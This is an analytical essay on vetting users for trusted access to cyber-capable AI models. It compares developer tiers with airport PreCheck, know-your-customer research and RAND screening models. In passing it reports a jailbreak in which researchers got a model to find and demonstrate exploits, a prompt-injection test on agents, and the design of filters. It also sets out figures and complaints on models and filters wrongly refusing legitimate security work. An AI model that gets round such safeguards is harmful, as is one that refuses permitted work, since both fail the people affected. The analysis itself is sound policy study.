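Anthropic can verify identity and competence from third-party records. It asks for links to registries, certification directories and issuers' pages, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. For authorisation and intent, it relies much more on attestation, a statement that the applicant makes and vouches for. A false attestation gives Anthropic grounds to remove a member later, but it doesn't stop that member from joining.

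Software can verify some attestations. Anthropic's console keeps a Defense Access workspace inactive while its keys last longer than seven days. In August, OpenAI told individual members of Daybreak Blue to set up a physical security key by 1 September, and its login system can confirm whether they have. But neither company can tell from an account's settings whether an employer ran background checks on its testers.

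Authorisation is hard to check when someone applies, because an owner's permission covers particular systems for a particular period, and most of the tests a member will run come later. A statement of work for a past test shows only that one client agreed to that test. A researcher can earn a CVE credit without anyone's permission by finding a flaw in a program on their own computer. Anthropic can therefore learn whether an applicant has a procedure for getting permission, but not whether the owner of the server in a later request has given it.

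Testing firms need a second approval. A firm that wants to use Claude for clients has to register each service separately and name a company officer who signs off. Anthropic's October rules also limited these services to code and systems that the customer owns or operates. This makes the firm's duties clearer, but Anthropic still approves a service rather than each target.

Evidence helps to establish intent only if malicious applicants are less likely to have it. Suppose that 95% of legitimate applicants and 80% of malicious ones could present a genuine passport. A passport would then multiply the odds that an applicant is legitimate by 95/80, or about 1.2. Now suppose that 60% of legitimate applicants and 10% of malicious ones could show a year of authorised client work. That record would multiply the odds by 6. The percentages are invented, but the difference is realistic because building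 a professional record takes longer than getting a passport. However, requiring the record would exclude the 40% of legitimate applicants in this example who don't have one.

Even a good record is indirect evidence of what an applicant will ask the model to do, because it describes past work. At a large firm, the record may also belong to a colleague, since Red Team Access can cover up to 75 people. Competence counts both for and against an applicant, because a skilled tester who turned malicious could do more with the model than a novice.

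### What PreCheck looks at instead

PreCheck relies much more on official records. The TSA's fingerprint check can link an applicant to a criminal record under another name, which matching a selfie to a passport can't do. Even so, most approved applicants get their Known Traveler Number within three to five days.

The TSA's *Disqualifying Offenses and Other Factors* specifies which criminal records disqualify an applicant. Some crimes disqualify an applicant for life, including murder, espionage, treason, terrorism and dealing in explosives. Others, such as robbery, smuggling, bribery and fraud, count only if the applicant was convicted within seven years of the application or left prison within five. An applicant who is wanted or under indictment for any listed crime is also disqualified until the case ends. The TSA also has discretion to refuse people over watchlist information, extensive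 convictions, more than 365 consecutive days in prison or past violations of transport security rules.

After approving members, the TSA rechecks their criminal histories throughout their five-year membership and may suspend them while it investigates what it finds.

The TSA has an easier job than an AI developer because any passenger may board a plane they have a ticket for, so it needs no evidence of competence or authorisation. But it has much the same difficulty judging intent. It infers what people will do from their past convictions, which are of little use for predicting who will offend for the first time.

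Anthropic's published lists don't include a criminal-record check by Anthropic itself. For the two higher tiers it leaves background checks to employers, so it depends on the quality of the employer's check and the honesty of the attestation. Individuals in Defense Access have no employer to run one. A developer could copy the PreCheck model but would need to rewrite its list of offences, which includes identity fraud and the unlawful transport of hazardous materials but doesn't name breaking into computers.

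### What happened when researchers tested KYC

Banks and company-formation firms have done know-your-customer checks for far longer than AI developers, and researchers have tested how well they do them. The best evidence concerns shell companies, which have a legal identity but no real business. Most are legitimate, but one that nobody can trace to its owner is useful for laundering money. Under international rules, firms that set up shell companies should collect proof of their customers' identity and check risky customers more closely.

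In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman invented 21 consultants and used their names to send more than 7,400 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. Each email requested help setting up a confidential company and asked what identity documents the firm would need. In 48% of the replies, firms didn't ask for proper identification, meaning a certified copy of a government photo ID, and in 22% they asked for no identification at all.

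The researchers also varied the emails at random. In the baseline version, the customer came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. In the corruption version, he came from a country with a reputation for corruption and worked in government procurement. In the terrorism version, he was a citizen of a country associated with terrorist financing and worked for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia. Other versions mentioned legal penalties or offered to pay extra for confidentiality. The results below are for the international sample, which included only a few American firms.

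| Version of the email | Emails sent | No ID required | Some ID required | Certified ID required | Refused | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,118 | 8.7% | 16.5% | 18.9% | 11.1% | 44.9% |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 8.9% | 14.0% | 15.2% | 8.4% | 53.6% |
| Terrorism risk | 425 | 5.4% | 11.1% | 15.3% | 10.1% | 58.1% |
| Penalties mentioned | 383 | 7.6% | 19.3% | 15.9% | 7.6% | 49.6% |
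| Extra payment offered | 381 | 6.0% | 17.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 49.9% |

The firms demanded certified documents less often from the riskier customers, mainly because fewer firms replied to them. Under the rules, they should have demanded these documents more often. Among the firms that did reply, about a third asked for certified ID in each of the first three versions. Many firms evidently avoided the suspicious customers, but those that stayed in touch checked them no more thoroughly than they checked a Norwegian customer.

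However, silence was not usually a sign of caution. When Findley and colleagues sent the silent firms a harmless question about whether they were still in business, the vast majority ignored that too. The effect of the extra payment was also less clear than the study's summary suggests. When the customer offered more money, firms asked for certified ID less often, but fewer firms offered a company without requiring any ID.

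The researchers summed up the risk as a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of firms a customer has to approach before one offers an untraceable company. The count is 1/*p*, where *p* is the share of approaches that succeed. Internationally, *p* was 8.4%, so a customer had to email about 12 firms on average.

A country's official rating was a poor guide to whether its firms would check customers' identities. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the international rules, rates countries on how well they comply. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) compared these ratings with the behaviour of 1,639 firms. Ratings on two of the three relevant rules predicted almost nothing, and ratings on the third explained less than 4% of the variation. Firms in tax havens complied more often than firms in rich countries, contrary to the usual assumption. A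 later survey found that roughly 70% of firms didn't know the international standards.

*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports a second round of about 5,400 emails, sent in 2020 and 2021, which showed no visible improvement after ten years of tighter rules. The share of approaches that led to an offer that required no ID rose from 8.7% to 10%, and full compliance fell from 9.7% to 5.6%, though refusals rose. The two rounds used different pools of firms, so the apparent decline may not be real.

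Banks did little better than small company-formation firms, which may simply be careless. In *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) formed real shell companies with different levels of risk and used them to ask for accounts at all the world's internationally connected banks. The banks treated high-risk and low-risk companies almost alike. How much money the customer would bring made just as little difference, so greed doesn't explain the result well. The researchers think banks follow fixed routines whoever the customer is.

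Senior FATF officials have reached a similar conclusion. Findley and colleagues quote its president, who in 2021 described "a widespread failure" of supervision and compliance and said most firms filled in forms correctly but ignored the real risks. In 2019 its executive secretary put the failure rate of banks' preventive measures at 100%. These were public remarks rather than measurements, but they carry some weight because both men had strong reasons to defend the system.

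Some of this doesn't apply to AI developers. The most common failure in the shell-company study was not asking for proper ID, whereas Anthropic's portal requires ID from every individual applicant. Money launderers could also try thousands of firms, but only a few developers offer frontier models. One strict developer therefore removes a larger share of an attacker's options than one strict firm would, although attackers can also turn to resellers and open-weight models.

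The finding about routines is more worrying. An evidence list makes decisions faster and more consistent, and applicants know what to prepare, but a reviewer can also confirm that all four items are present without asking whether they make sense together. A year-old company with two certified testers and one redacted report may be a real testing firm or a front, and telling which requires the judgement that banks failed to show. OpenAI hopes to grant access by objective criteria, with as much automation as possible, and this carries the same risk.

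The research also shows that a registration number proves little when the register doesn't check identities. In 2022, Findley and colleagues reported that Britain's company register did not require owners to prove their identity, and that its entries included a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven. Anthropic reduces the problem by also checking the ID of the person who applies, but that person may not control the company.

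### Who is left out

Individuals can't join either of Anthropic's higher tiers, however skilled they are. Anthropic doesn't explain why, but an organisation can offer safeguards that an individual usually can't, such as managed devices, background checks and colleagues who might notice something wrong. The rule disadvantages independent researchers and volunteers who maintain open-source software. A volunteer whose code runs in thousands of companies can use Defense Access to confirm a flaw but can't join the tier for exploit development, even though a junior employee of an approved firm may have access to it. Exceptions are possible, since OpenAI admits a few individuals to Daybreak Red.

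Organisations also face tests unrelated to skill. In October, Anthropic explained that it considers an organisation's legal environment, because a government might compel the organisation to share its access. It also considers who the work is ultimately for, and is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because it sees a higher risk that someone will pass on or repurpose the capabilities. By December it had removed this list of reasons from the page.

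The security argument for these tests is sound but limited, since even an honest security firm can't refuse a lawful order from its own government. But a firm can't change which government it answers to. A small testing firm that lacks a certificate can get one and reapply after a week, while a firm rejected for its country has no better evidence to offer. The test of a firm's customers is also crude, because a contractor that protects police records from thieves has the same clients as one that breaks into suspects' phones.

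Government red teams can still apply to Anthropic directly. Their evidence list is similar to the one for companies, but they don't have to prove that their organisation has a security programme.

Applicants don't always learn why they failed. In August, OpenAI told people whose Daybreak verification had failed that its support staff could not explain or override the result, and that it offered no retries or appeals. Withholding the reason makes it harder for attackers to learn what to change, but it also keeps legitimate applicants from correcting a mistake.

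### The US government's part

The best argument for involving governments in reviews like the one for Specialized Access is that they know things about applicants that a company can't find out, such as which firms act as fronts for foreign intelligence services. Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, government officials also have a public responsibility for power grids and payment systems.

The formal basis for their involvement is a White House executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models these are, using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted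 partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing.

The order also directs the cybersecurity agency CISA to help operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. These organisations would struggle to assemble the evidence that an in-house red team could.

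Ten days later, without waiting for the framework, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The models were back by 1 July. The directive barred foreign nationals, a screening rule of the simplest kind. Nationality is easy to check on a passport but is a poor guide to intent. The rule shut out a hospital's security team in Lyon while letting in a criminal in Ohio. The directive also covered Fable 5, the version for the general public (Brennan Center 2026).

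PreCheck also excludes most foreigners, since the TSA accepts only US citizens, nationals and lawful permanent residents, but the people it excludes lose only access to a faster security lane.

Critics objected mainly to how the government made its decision. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary. Amazon's report of a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) apparently prompted it, and there was no formal test or agreed threshold. The article adds that export-control law was not designed for this purpose. According to PYMNTS, Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the subsequent approvals "opaque, almost vibes-based". Stratfor worries that limits on releases and exports will slow American developers and help Chinese rivals sell competing models.

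The framework has not settled these complaints. The administration reportedly completed it in early August but didn't publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* considers it voluntary in name only. In mid-October, Conner still could not tell which models the framework covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

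Screening that relies on intelligence requires some secrecy, but a government can still tell applicants most of the rules. The TSA, for example, keeps its watchlists secret but publishes its disqualifying offences, time limits and citizenship rule. Organisations that want access to a covered model have no comparable published list.

### The privacy cost

Applicants who accept all these rules must still hand over sensitive personal data. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that the system turns the selfie into a template of the user's facial geometry to compare with the ID. It also notes that Founders Fund, a venture firm that backs Persona, has invested in Anthropic. The chat service Discord chose Persona for age checks in February 2026, then reversed the decision after users objected.

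Anthropic answers some of these concerns. Persona holds the ID and selfie, and Anthropic opens the records only when it needs to, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic promises not to train models on the data, share it for marketing or collect more than it needs, but it will comply with valid legal demands. These promises limit what the two companies do with the data, but it could still be stolen, and people can't replace their face the way they can replace a passport.

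This requirement is less intrusive than the fingerprinting PreCheck requires, and without it a developer would have no real person to hold responsible for misuse. It is a greater burden for researchers who work under a pseudonym, perhaps to protect themselves from the criminals or governments they investigate.

OpenAI may verify an enterprise customer by reviewing the whole organisation instead of checking each user's ID. Fewer people then have to send their passports to a contractor, but OpenAI has to trust the employer to know who its testers are.

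## Setting the threshold between refused defenders and admitted attackers

However much evidence a developer collects about a user, it still has to decide how much is enough to grant access. Requiring more evidence keeps out more attackers but also turns away more people who would have used the model to repair flaws. Filters on individual requests involve the same tradeoff.

### The threshold curve

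Suppose a developer gives every applicant a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and rejects anyone who scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold keeps out more malicious applicants but also rejects more legitimate ones, because the two groups' scores overlap. An honest security tester with a three-month-old company and no public record can look much like someone running a front company.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off, with the false positive rate (the share of legitimate applicants the developer rejects) on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical axis. Each threshold gives one point on the curve, from the bottom left, where the developer rejects nobody, to the top right, where it rejects everybody. Random guessing gives a straight diagonal line. The better the check, the further its curve bends above that line, towards the top left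 corner.

The table shows three thresholds for one invented check, applied to 10,000 applicants of whom 20 are malicious.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate | Attackers admitted | Legitimate applicants rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 60% | 1% | 8 | 100 |
| Middle | 90% | 10% | 2 | 998 |
| Strict | 98% | 40% | 0.4 on average | 3,992 |

Moving from the lenient threshold to the middle one keeps out 6 more attackers and rejects about 900 more legitimate applicants, or about 150 for each attacker. Moving from the middle threshold to the strict one rejects almost 1,900 legitimate applicants for each additional attacker kept out. This ratio tends to rise as the threshold gets stricter because a check catches the most obvious attackers first.

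To refuse fewer defenders and also admit fewer attackers, the developer needs a better check. Anthropic calls it a major challenge to make safeguards both strong and precise enough. One way to improve the check is to give it more information. Wybitul argues that a filter has to infer a request's context from what the user types, which an attacker can invent, whereas a verified credential is harder to fake.

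Another way is to examine the same information more carefully. The filter on Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's public model released in September 2026, works rather like primary and secondary screening. According to the model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), a probe first reads the model's internal activity on all traffic and flags whatever looks related to hacking. A separate language model then examines the flagged conversations, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block.

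### When attackers are rare

At the middle threshold, the developer rejects 18 of the 20 attackers and admits the other two. It also rejects 998 of the 9,980 legitimate applicants. The check classifies about 90% of each group correctly, but about 98% of the people rejected are legitimate because legitimate applicants far outnumber attackers.

All these inputs are invented, and a developer knows least about the base rate. The next table uses the same check and changes only the number of attackers among the 10,000 applicants.

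| Malicious applicants | Attackers rejected | Legitimate applicants rejected | Innocent share of those rejected | Attackers admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1,000 | 99.8% | 0.2 |
| 20 | 18 | 998 | 98% | 2 |
| 200 | 180 | 980 | 84% | 20 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 900 | 50% | 100 |

The number of wrongly rejected people barely changes, while the number of admitted attackers rises 500-fold. A developer therefore can't use the number of complaints it receives to work out how many attackers it has admitted. Many complaints don't prove that a check is bad either, because most of the people rejected by even a good check are innocent when attackers are rare. In the original example, about 85% of rejected people would still be innocent if the developer cut the false positive rate from 10% to 1% without missing more attackers.

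The share of applicants who are attackers probably also differs between tiers, because attackers choose where to apply. A tier that allows exploit development is worth more effort to them than one limited to sorting security alerts.

### What each mistake costs

To choose a point on the curve, a developer must compare the harm from the two errors. Let *p* be the probability that an applicant is malicious, given all the evidence. Let *H* be the harm from admitting a malicious user, and *B* the harm from refusing a legitimate one. Assume that correct decisions cause no harm.

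Admitting the applicant has an expected cost of *pH*, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*B*. The developer should refuse when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*

which rearranges to

*p* > *B*/(*B* + *H*)

*H* and *B* both depend on what other tools are available. *H* is the extra harm an attacker can do with this model compared with the next best tool, and *B* is what a defender loses by having to use a weaker one.

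If *B* is $10,000 and *H* is $1 million, the developer should refuse anyone whose probability of malice is above about 1%. In the example with 20 attackers, 1.8% of the people who fail the check and 0.02% of those who pass are malicious, so the developer should refuse those who fail and admit those who pass. If *H* is $100 million instead, the threshold falls to 0.01%, and the developer should refuse even those who pass. It would then have to find a better check or keep the capability closed.

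A small chance of a very large loss can have a similar effect. Suppose one malicious user in 1,000 would cause $10 billion of damage and the others $1 million each. The average harm is then about $11 million, and the threshold falls from 1% to 0.09%. Almost all of that change comes from the rare catastrophe, which is also the hardest part to estimate. Anyone who assumes a large enough disaster can justify refusing almost everybody. But refusals can also lead to disasters, such as when a developer refuses the maintainer of a program that thousands of hospitals run, so estimates of *B* should account for rare and extreme cases too.

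*H* and *B* also vary by tier. An attacker gains relatively little from Anthropic's Defense Access, which doesn't cover exploit development. Specialized Access covers attacks on power grids, so *H* could be enormous. *B* may be high as well, because teams authorized to test such systems have few alternatives. The threshold depends on the ratio of *B* to *H*. If *H* is 1,000 times higher than in the lower tier and *B* is 10 times higher, the highest probability of being an attacker that the developer should accept for an applicant is about a hundredth of what it was in the lower tier.

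*H* falls as other tools catch up. Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, as an example in its draft scale for rating jailbreaks. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021 would have rated as serious. Today it would score zero for capability gain, because every scanner detects the flaw.

For *B*, the delay alone can be a significant loss. Helton (2026) writes in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* that AI agents help a red team reach its objectives much faster. If restricted models are about six months ahead of open-weight ones, a defender who spends two months getting approved loses a third of that head start.

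A blocked request usually harms a user less than a rejected application does. When the filter flags a request to Fable 5, Anthropic sends it to the older Claude Opus 4.8 in most of its products, so the user still gets an answer. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi argues that falling back to Opus about 5% of the time should be compared with using Opus all the time, which was the practical alternative. This argument works for a programmer who triggers the filter occasionally, but it is much weaker for a security team whose requests may trigger it all day.

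### How the costs compare with an airport's

Airports can select innocent passengers for extra screening much more freely, because the mistake delays each of them by only a few minutes. If those minutes are worth $5 and a successful attack costs $1 billion, an extra search is worthwhile, ignoring staff time, when it has more than a 1 in 200 million chance of preventing an attack. This helps explain why the TSA searches even some PreCheck members at random.

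Keeping a passenger off a plane harms them far more than searching them a second time, and under the US Secure Flight program it requires a match with the no-fly list. Rejecting a defender is more like keeping a passenger off the plane, because the defender may leave flaws unpatched for weeks. But the model's developer often rejects people because it lacks evidence in their favour, without having found anything against them.

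Someone who smuggles a weapon through an airport checkpoint can usually attack one flight, but a user with a working exploit can try it on every organisation that runs the vulnerable software and hasn't installed a fix. Most of those attacks will cause financial losses and disruption rather than deaths, but there may be thousands of them. Because refusing defenders and admitting attackers can both cause serious harm, AI developers have more reason than airports to pay for a better check instead of just moving the threshold.

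### Anthropic's safety margin

Anthropic sets the filters on its public models to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin" and says it was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier release. Anthropic expected the false positives to frustrate users but accepted them so it could make the model's other abilities widely available.

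The filter sorts requests into four classes, which the company described in a later post.

| Class | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of water or power systems, hiding an intrusion | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding flaws that other available models miss | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
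| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, responding to an attack | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Anthropic justifies the first class on the grounds that these activities offer attackers far more than they offer defenders, so *H* is very large relative to *B* in the cost rule. *B* isn't zero, because Anthropic accepts that defenders regularly use some of these techniques, such as evading defences. It prohibits them anyway because they appear so often in real attacks.

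The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Many unblock only one narrow behaviour, so if the filter already blocks a wide band of harmless requests, a minor jailbreak may unblock only some of those. This is roughly what happened in June, when Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several flaws and demonstrate how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration.

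Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The cost rule gives little support for this change on its own, because the behaviour gave attackers almost nothing new. But export controls were keeping the whole model offline at the time. If the stricter filter helped end the controls, defenders were probably better off with it.

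Anthropic has since loosened its filters. Claude Opus 5, released in July, lets anyone look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software. It still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which companies usually distribute software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 explains that attackers more often search compiled programs. The form of the code is a clue to who is asking, since a program's owner normally has the source. It is a weaker clue for open-source software, whose source anyone can read.

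According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% two months after launch, while still barring dual-use work such as virology. Starting strict and loosening later makes sense because a developer can relax a filter next month but can't take back an exploit. However, strict filters also hold back defenders in the first months after a release, when their head start is most valuable.

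### Measured error rates

The clearest published rates come from a test of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in the Fable 5.1 system card. The test used 61 malicious prompts, such as requests to create malware, and 61 permitted ones, such as requests to test a website for vulnerabilities. Each model received every prompt ten times. Anthropic ran the test without its separate filters, so the results mainly reflect the models' training.

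| Model | Malicious requests refused | Permitted requests not completed |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 1.6% |
| Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 1.0% |
| Opus 5 | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 3.1% |

Among 10,000 requests, 20 of them malicious, Mythos 5 would refuse about 1.4 more malicious requests than Opus 5 but fail on about 70 more legitimate ones, or roughly 50 for each additional malicious request it refused. Sonnet 5 has the same detection rate as Mythos 5 and three times as many false positives, but one or two prompts could account for the whole difference, because a single prompt that a model always refuses adds 1.6 percentage points to its false positive rate.

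Sonnet 5 is also at a different point on the curve from its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 refuses malicious cyber requests much more reliably, but also refuses more legitimate ones.

The trained models rarely refuse harmless requests. In a test across 16 policy areas, run without the filters, Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless prompts through the API and 0.34% on Anthropic's website. The filters therefore probably cause most of the mistaken blocks that customers notice.

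To test the filters, Anthropic sampled cyber-related traffic from two older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Opus 5's filters blocked far fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's did, and Fable 5.1's fell in between. On a separate set of harmful examples, Anthropic found that Opus 5's filters caught nearly as many as Fable 5's. These results suggest that Opus 5's filters are better at telling defensive use from harmful use, and don't just apply a looser threshold. But Anthropic also changed its policy on what to allow, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from better recognition. A language model also graded the sessions, so any mistakes that both it and the filters make would go unnoticed.

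OpenAI reports a "Pareto improvement" for GPT-6 Astra over GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning Astra handles unsafe requests more safely and refuses fewer harmless ones. The comparison covers difficult requests in general, so it doesn't show that security professionals are mistakenly refused less often.

When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic said that in ordinary use it fell back to the older model in under 5% of sessions (The Hacker News, 2026). That figure includes correct blocks, so mistaken ones must affect fewer than 5% of sessions overall. The rate for security work could still be much higher, because the average includes people who use the model to write letters or plan holidays. In a test where attackers hid instructions in the material an AI agent was working on, Fable 5.1 fell back in about half of the coding runs, but in under 10% of the runs that involved other tools or operating a computer. Many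 of those blocks may have been correct, since the material contained attacks.

Security researchers have described some blocks that look plainly wrong. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM X-Force complained that Fable refused even to read a blog post, and Matt Suiche, a longtime security specialist, said asking for secure code was enough to trigger the downgrade. Both complaints appear in *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article that draws on TechCrunch's reporting. The complaints show that such errors happened in June, but not how often, and Anthropic has since changed the filter.

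All these tests concern requests. Error rates for applications are harder to measure because a developer seldom learns whether a person it rejected was innocent. It could estimate how many were by giving a random sample of rejected applications a full manual review.

### Rejected applicants and their remedies

The public evidence about wrongly rejected applicants is anecdotal. In the OpenAI forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher described passing the identity check but still being told that the account was unverified or ineligible. The researcher said that Anthropic had approved them instantly, and that OpenAI had approved a colleague on the same team after a few tries on different devices. Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm whether this was a software fault or a deliberate refusal.

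OpenAI has acknowledged one larger failure. On 19 August, users in the thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* began reporting that they had lost their Daybreak Blue approval without warning. Staff blamed a technical issue and asked those affected to verify again. Several users then reported being rejected, and some said they were locked out after three attempts. OpenAI has since apologised for its error, but it still requires these users to reapply under current rules and doesn't guarantee that they will regain access. Its explanation doesn't make clear whether the original approvals or the later removals were the mistake.

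OpenAI lets a rejected applicant try again only if the verification page offers another attempt, and support staff can't override the decision. But people who already have access can ask support to look into why a clearly defensive request was blocked.

Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, but recommends this mainly for people whose circumstances have changed or who can provide stronger evidence. This is sensible because repeating the same application helps only if the check is inconsistent. If a check catches an attacker 90% of the time and each decision is independent, an attacker who applies three times has a 27% chance of getting in. If the check always reaches the same result from the same evidence, retrying helps neither the attacker nor the wrongly rejected defender.

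An appeal to a person who can consider new evidence works better. Suppose all 1,016 people rejected at the middle threshold appeal, and the reviewer clears 90% of the legitimate applicants and mistakenly clears 10% of the attackers. About 898 defenders then get access, along with 1.8 attackers on average, or roughly 500 defenders for each attacker. Before counting the cost of 1,016 reviews, the appeals are worthwhile if *H* is less than about 500 times *B*. These figures are invented too, but they show that an appeals process can be worth having even if it admits some attackers.

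Because Anthropic can grant a lower tier during a review, a wrong or slow decision harms a testing firm less. Anthropic can therefore justify a stricter threshold for Red Team Access than it could if it offered no interim tier. An individual whom OpenAI rejects for Daybreak Blue has no lower tier to fall back on and remains under the standard safeguards that led them to apply.

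## Deciding how far to relax safeguards for admitted users

A developer that has admitted a user still has to decide which safeguards to lift. It needs to give a penetration tester who spent weeks applying enough access to justify the effort, without giving almost full access to an attacker who fooled the check. Airports have to make the same decision about trusted travellers, and researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, modelled it shortly before the PreCheck programme began.

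### How the RAND model works

*Assessing the Security Benefits of a Trusted Traveler Program* (Jackson, Chan and LaTourrette, 2011) assumes that a checkpoint has a fixed amount of resources, such as officers' time or money for scanners. Without a programme, the checkpoint spends the same amount on every passenger, but with one it spends less on each trusted traveller and shares the savings among all the other passengers.

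The chance of catching an attacker is

*P* = 1 − e^(−*r*)

where *r* is the effort spent on each person. The formula comes from the mathematics of search, which relates the time spent looking for something to the chance of finding it. Detection rises steeply at first and then flattens, so extra effort achieves less and less.

Suppose a checkpoint catches 60% of attackers, which corresponds to an *r* of about 0.92. It then classes half the passengers as trusted, halves the effort it spends on each of them, and moves the saved effort to everyone else. For trusted passengers, *r* falls to 0.46 and detection falls to about 37%. For everyone else, *r* rises to 1.37 and detection rises to about 75%. If all the attackers are in the ordinary line, the checkpoint therefore catches about 75% of them instead of 60%. Cutting the effort spent on trusted passengers by three-quarters instead of half would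 raise this to 80%.

The gain depends heavily on the share of passengers who are trusted. If only 10% were trusted, halving the effort spent on them would allow less than 6% more effort for each of the others.

### When attackers apply too

Attackers have a reason to want lighter screening. In the paper's main example, ordinary screening catches 80% of attackers, so without a programme, 20 out of 100 get through. The programme's background check rejects 70% of the attackers who apply and 20% of the innocent applicants. Rejected attackers face no penalty and go through ordinary screening.

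Suppose that half the public and a quarter of the attackers apply, and that the checkpoint cuts its effort on trusted travellers by 75%. The calculation runs as follows:

1. The check accepts 80% of the innocent applicants, so 40% of the public becomes trusted.
2. The checkpoint saves three-quarters of its effort on that 40%. Sharing this among the other 60% gives each of them 50% more screening.
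3. Of the 25 attackers who apply, 7.5 become trusted on average. The other 92.5 use the ordinary line.
4. The trusted line misses 67% of its attackers, or 5.0 of them. The ordinary line misses only 8.9%, or 8.3 of them.

In total, 13.3 attackers get through instead of 20. The trusted line is now much easier to beat, but the improvement in the ordinary line outweighs this.

The table shows how many attackers get through in other cases, including some with a better check that rejects 90% of attackers and 10% of innocent applicants. Each figure assumes the checkpoint uses the best cut for that case, up to a limit of 75%.

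| Check (attackers / innocents rejected) | Share of public applying | No attackers apply | 25% apply | 50% apply | All apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% / 20% | 10% | 18.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 70% / 20% | 25% | 14.8 | 18.5 | 19.8 | 20.0 |
| 70% / 20% | 50% | 8.9 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 19.6 |
| 90% / 10% | 10% | 17.7 | 19.0 | 19.7 | 20.0 |
| 90% / 10% | 25% | 14.1 | 15.4 | 16.7 | 18.7 |
| 90% / 10% | 50% | 7.5 | 8.9 | 10.4 | 13.3 |

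A programme that uses the weaker check and attracts 10% of the public achieves nothing once a quarter of the attackers apply. With the better check and half the public applying, the programme cuts the number of attackers who get through by a third, even if every attacker applies.

Most of the better check's advantage comes from rejecting more attackers. Rejecting fewer innocent people helps only a little in this model, because it saves effort by slightly increasing the number of trusted travellers. Wrongly rejecting a defender is a much larger loss for an AI developer, so reducing those errors is worth more than it is in the model.

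### Choosing the size of the cut

The best cut depends on how many attackers become trusted. When half the public applies and the weaker check is used, Jackson and colleagues' formula gives a best cut of 75% (the maximum) if a quarter of attackers apply, about 50% if half do, and only about 16% if all do.

In the last case, by the same formula, any cut larger than about a third would let through more attackers than having no programme, and a 75% cut would let through about 26. Nobody running a checkpoint knows what share of attackers will apply, so the paper recommends designing a programme in which any plausible cut is an improvement, rather than trying to find the perfect cut. A better check and more public participation both make that easier, although a more expensive or intrusive check may discourage the public from applying.

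The researchers also warn that real screening changes in steps. An airport line either has a body scanner or doesn't, and adding idle officers doesn't improve screening. With AI models, the steps can be very large. Even without its filters, GPT-5.6 Sol completed almost no requests about advanced attack techniques, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed almost all of them. A developer with only those options can't adjust its safeguards by a few percentage points.

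In May, OpenAI partly addressed this problem by advising most defenders to start with GPT-5.5 under trusted access and to consider GPT-5.5-Cyber only if authorised work still ran into refusals. It said that GPT-5.5 under trusted access could handle the vast majority of legitimate defensive work. OpenAI intended the first version of the cyber model to be more permissive, but not much more capable. For a team that reviews code and checks patches, this last and largest relaxation of safeguards would therefore add risk with little benefit.

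### If the saved effort goes to nobody

All the gains in the table come from better screening in the ordinary line. RAND's *Costs, Benefits, and Efficiency of Aviation Security Measures* (2012) states that a programme can improve overall security even if some attackers get in, but only if participation is high and the savings go into screening everyone else.

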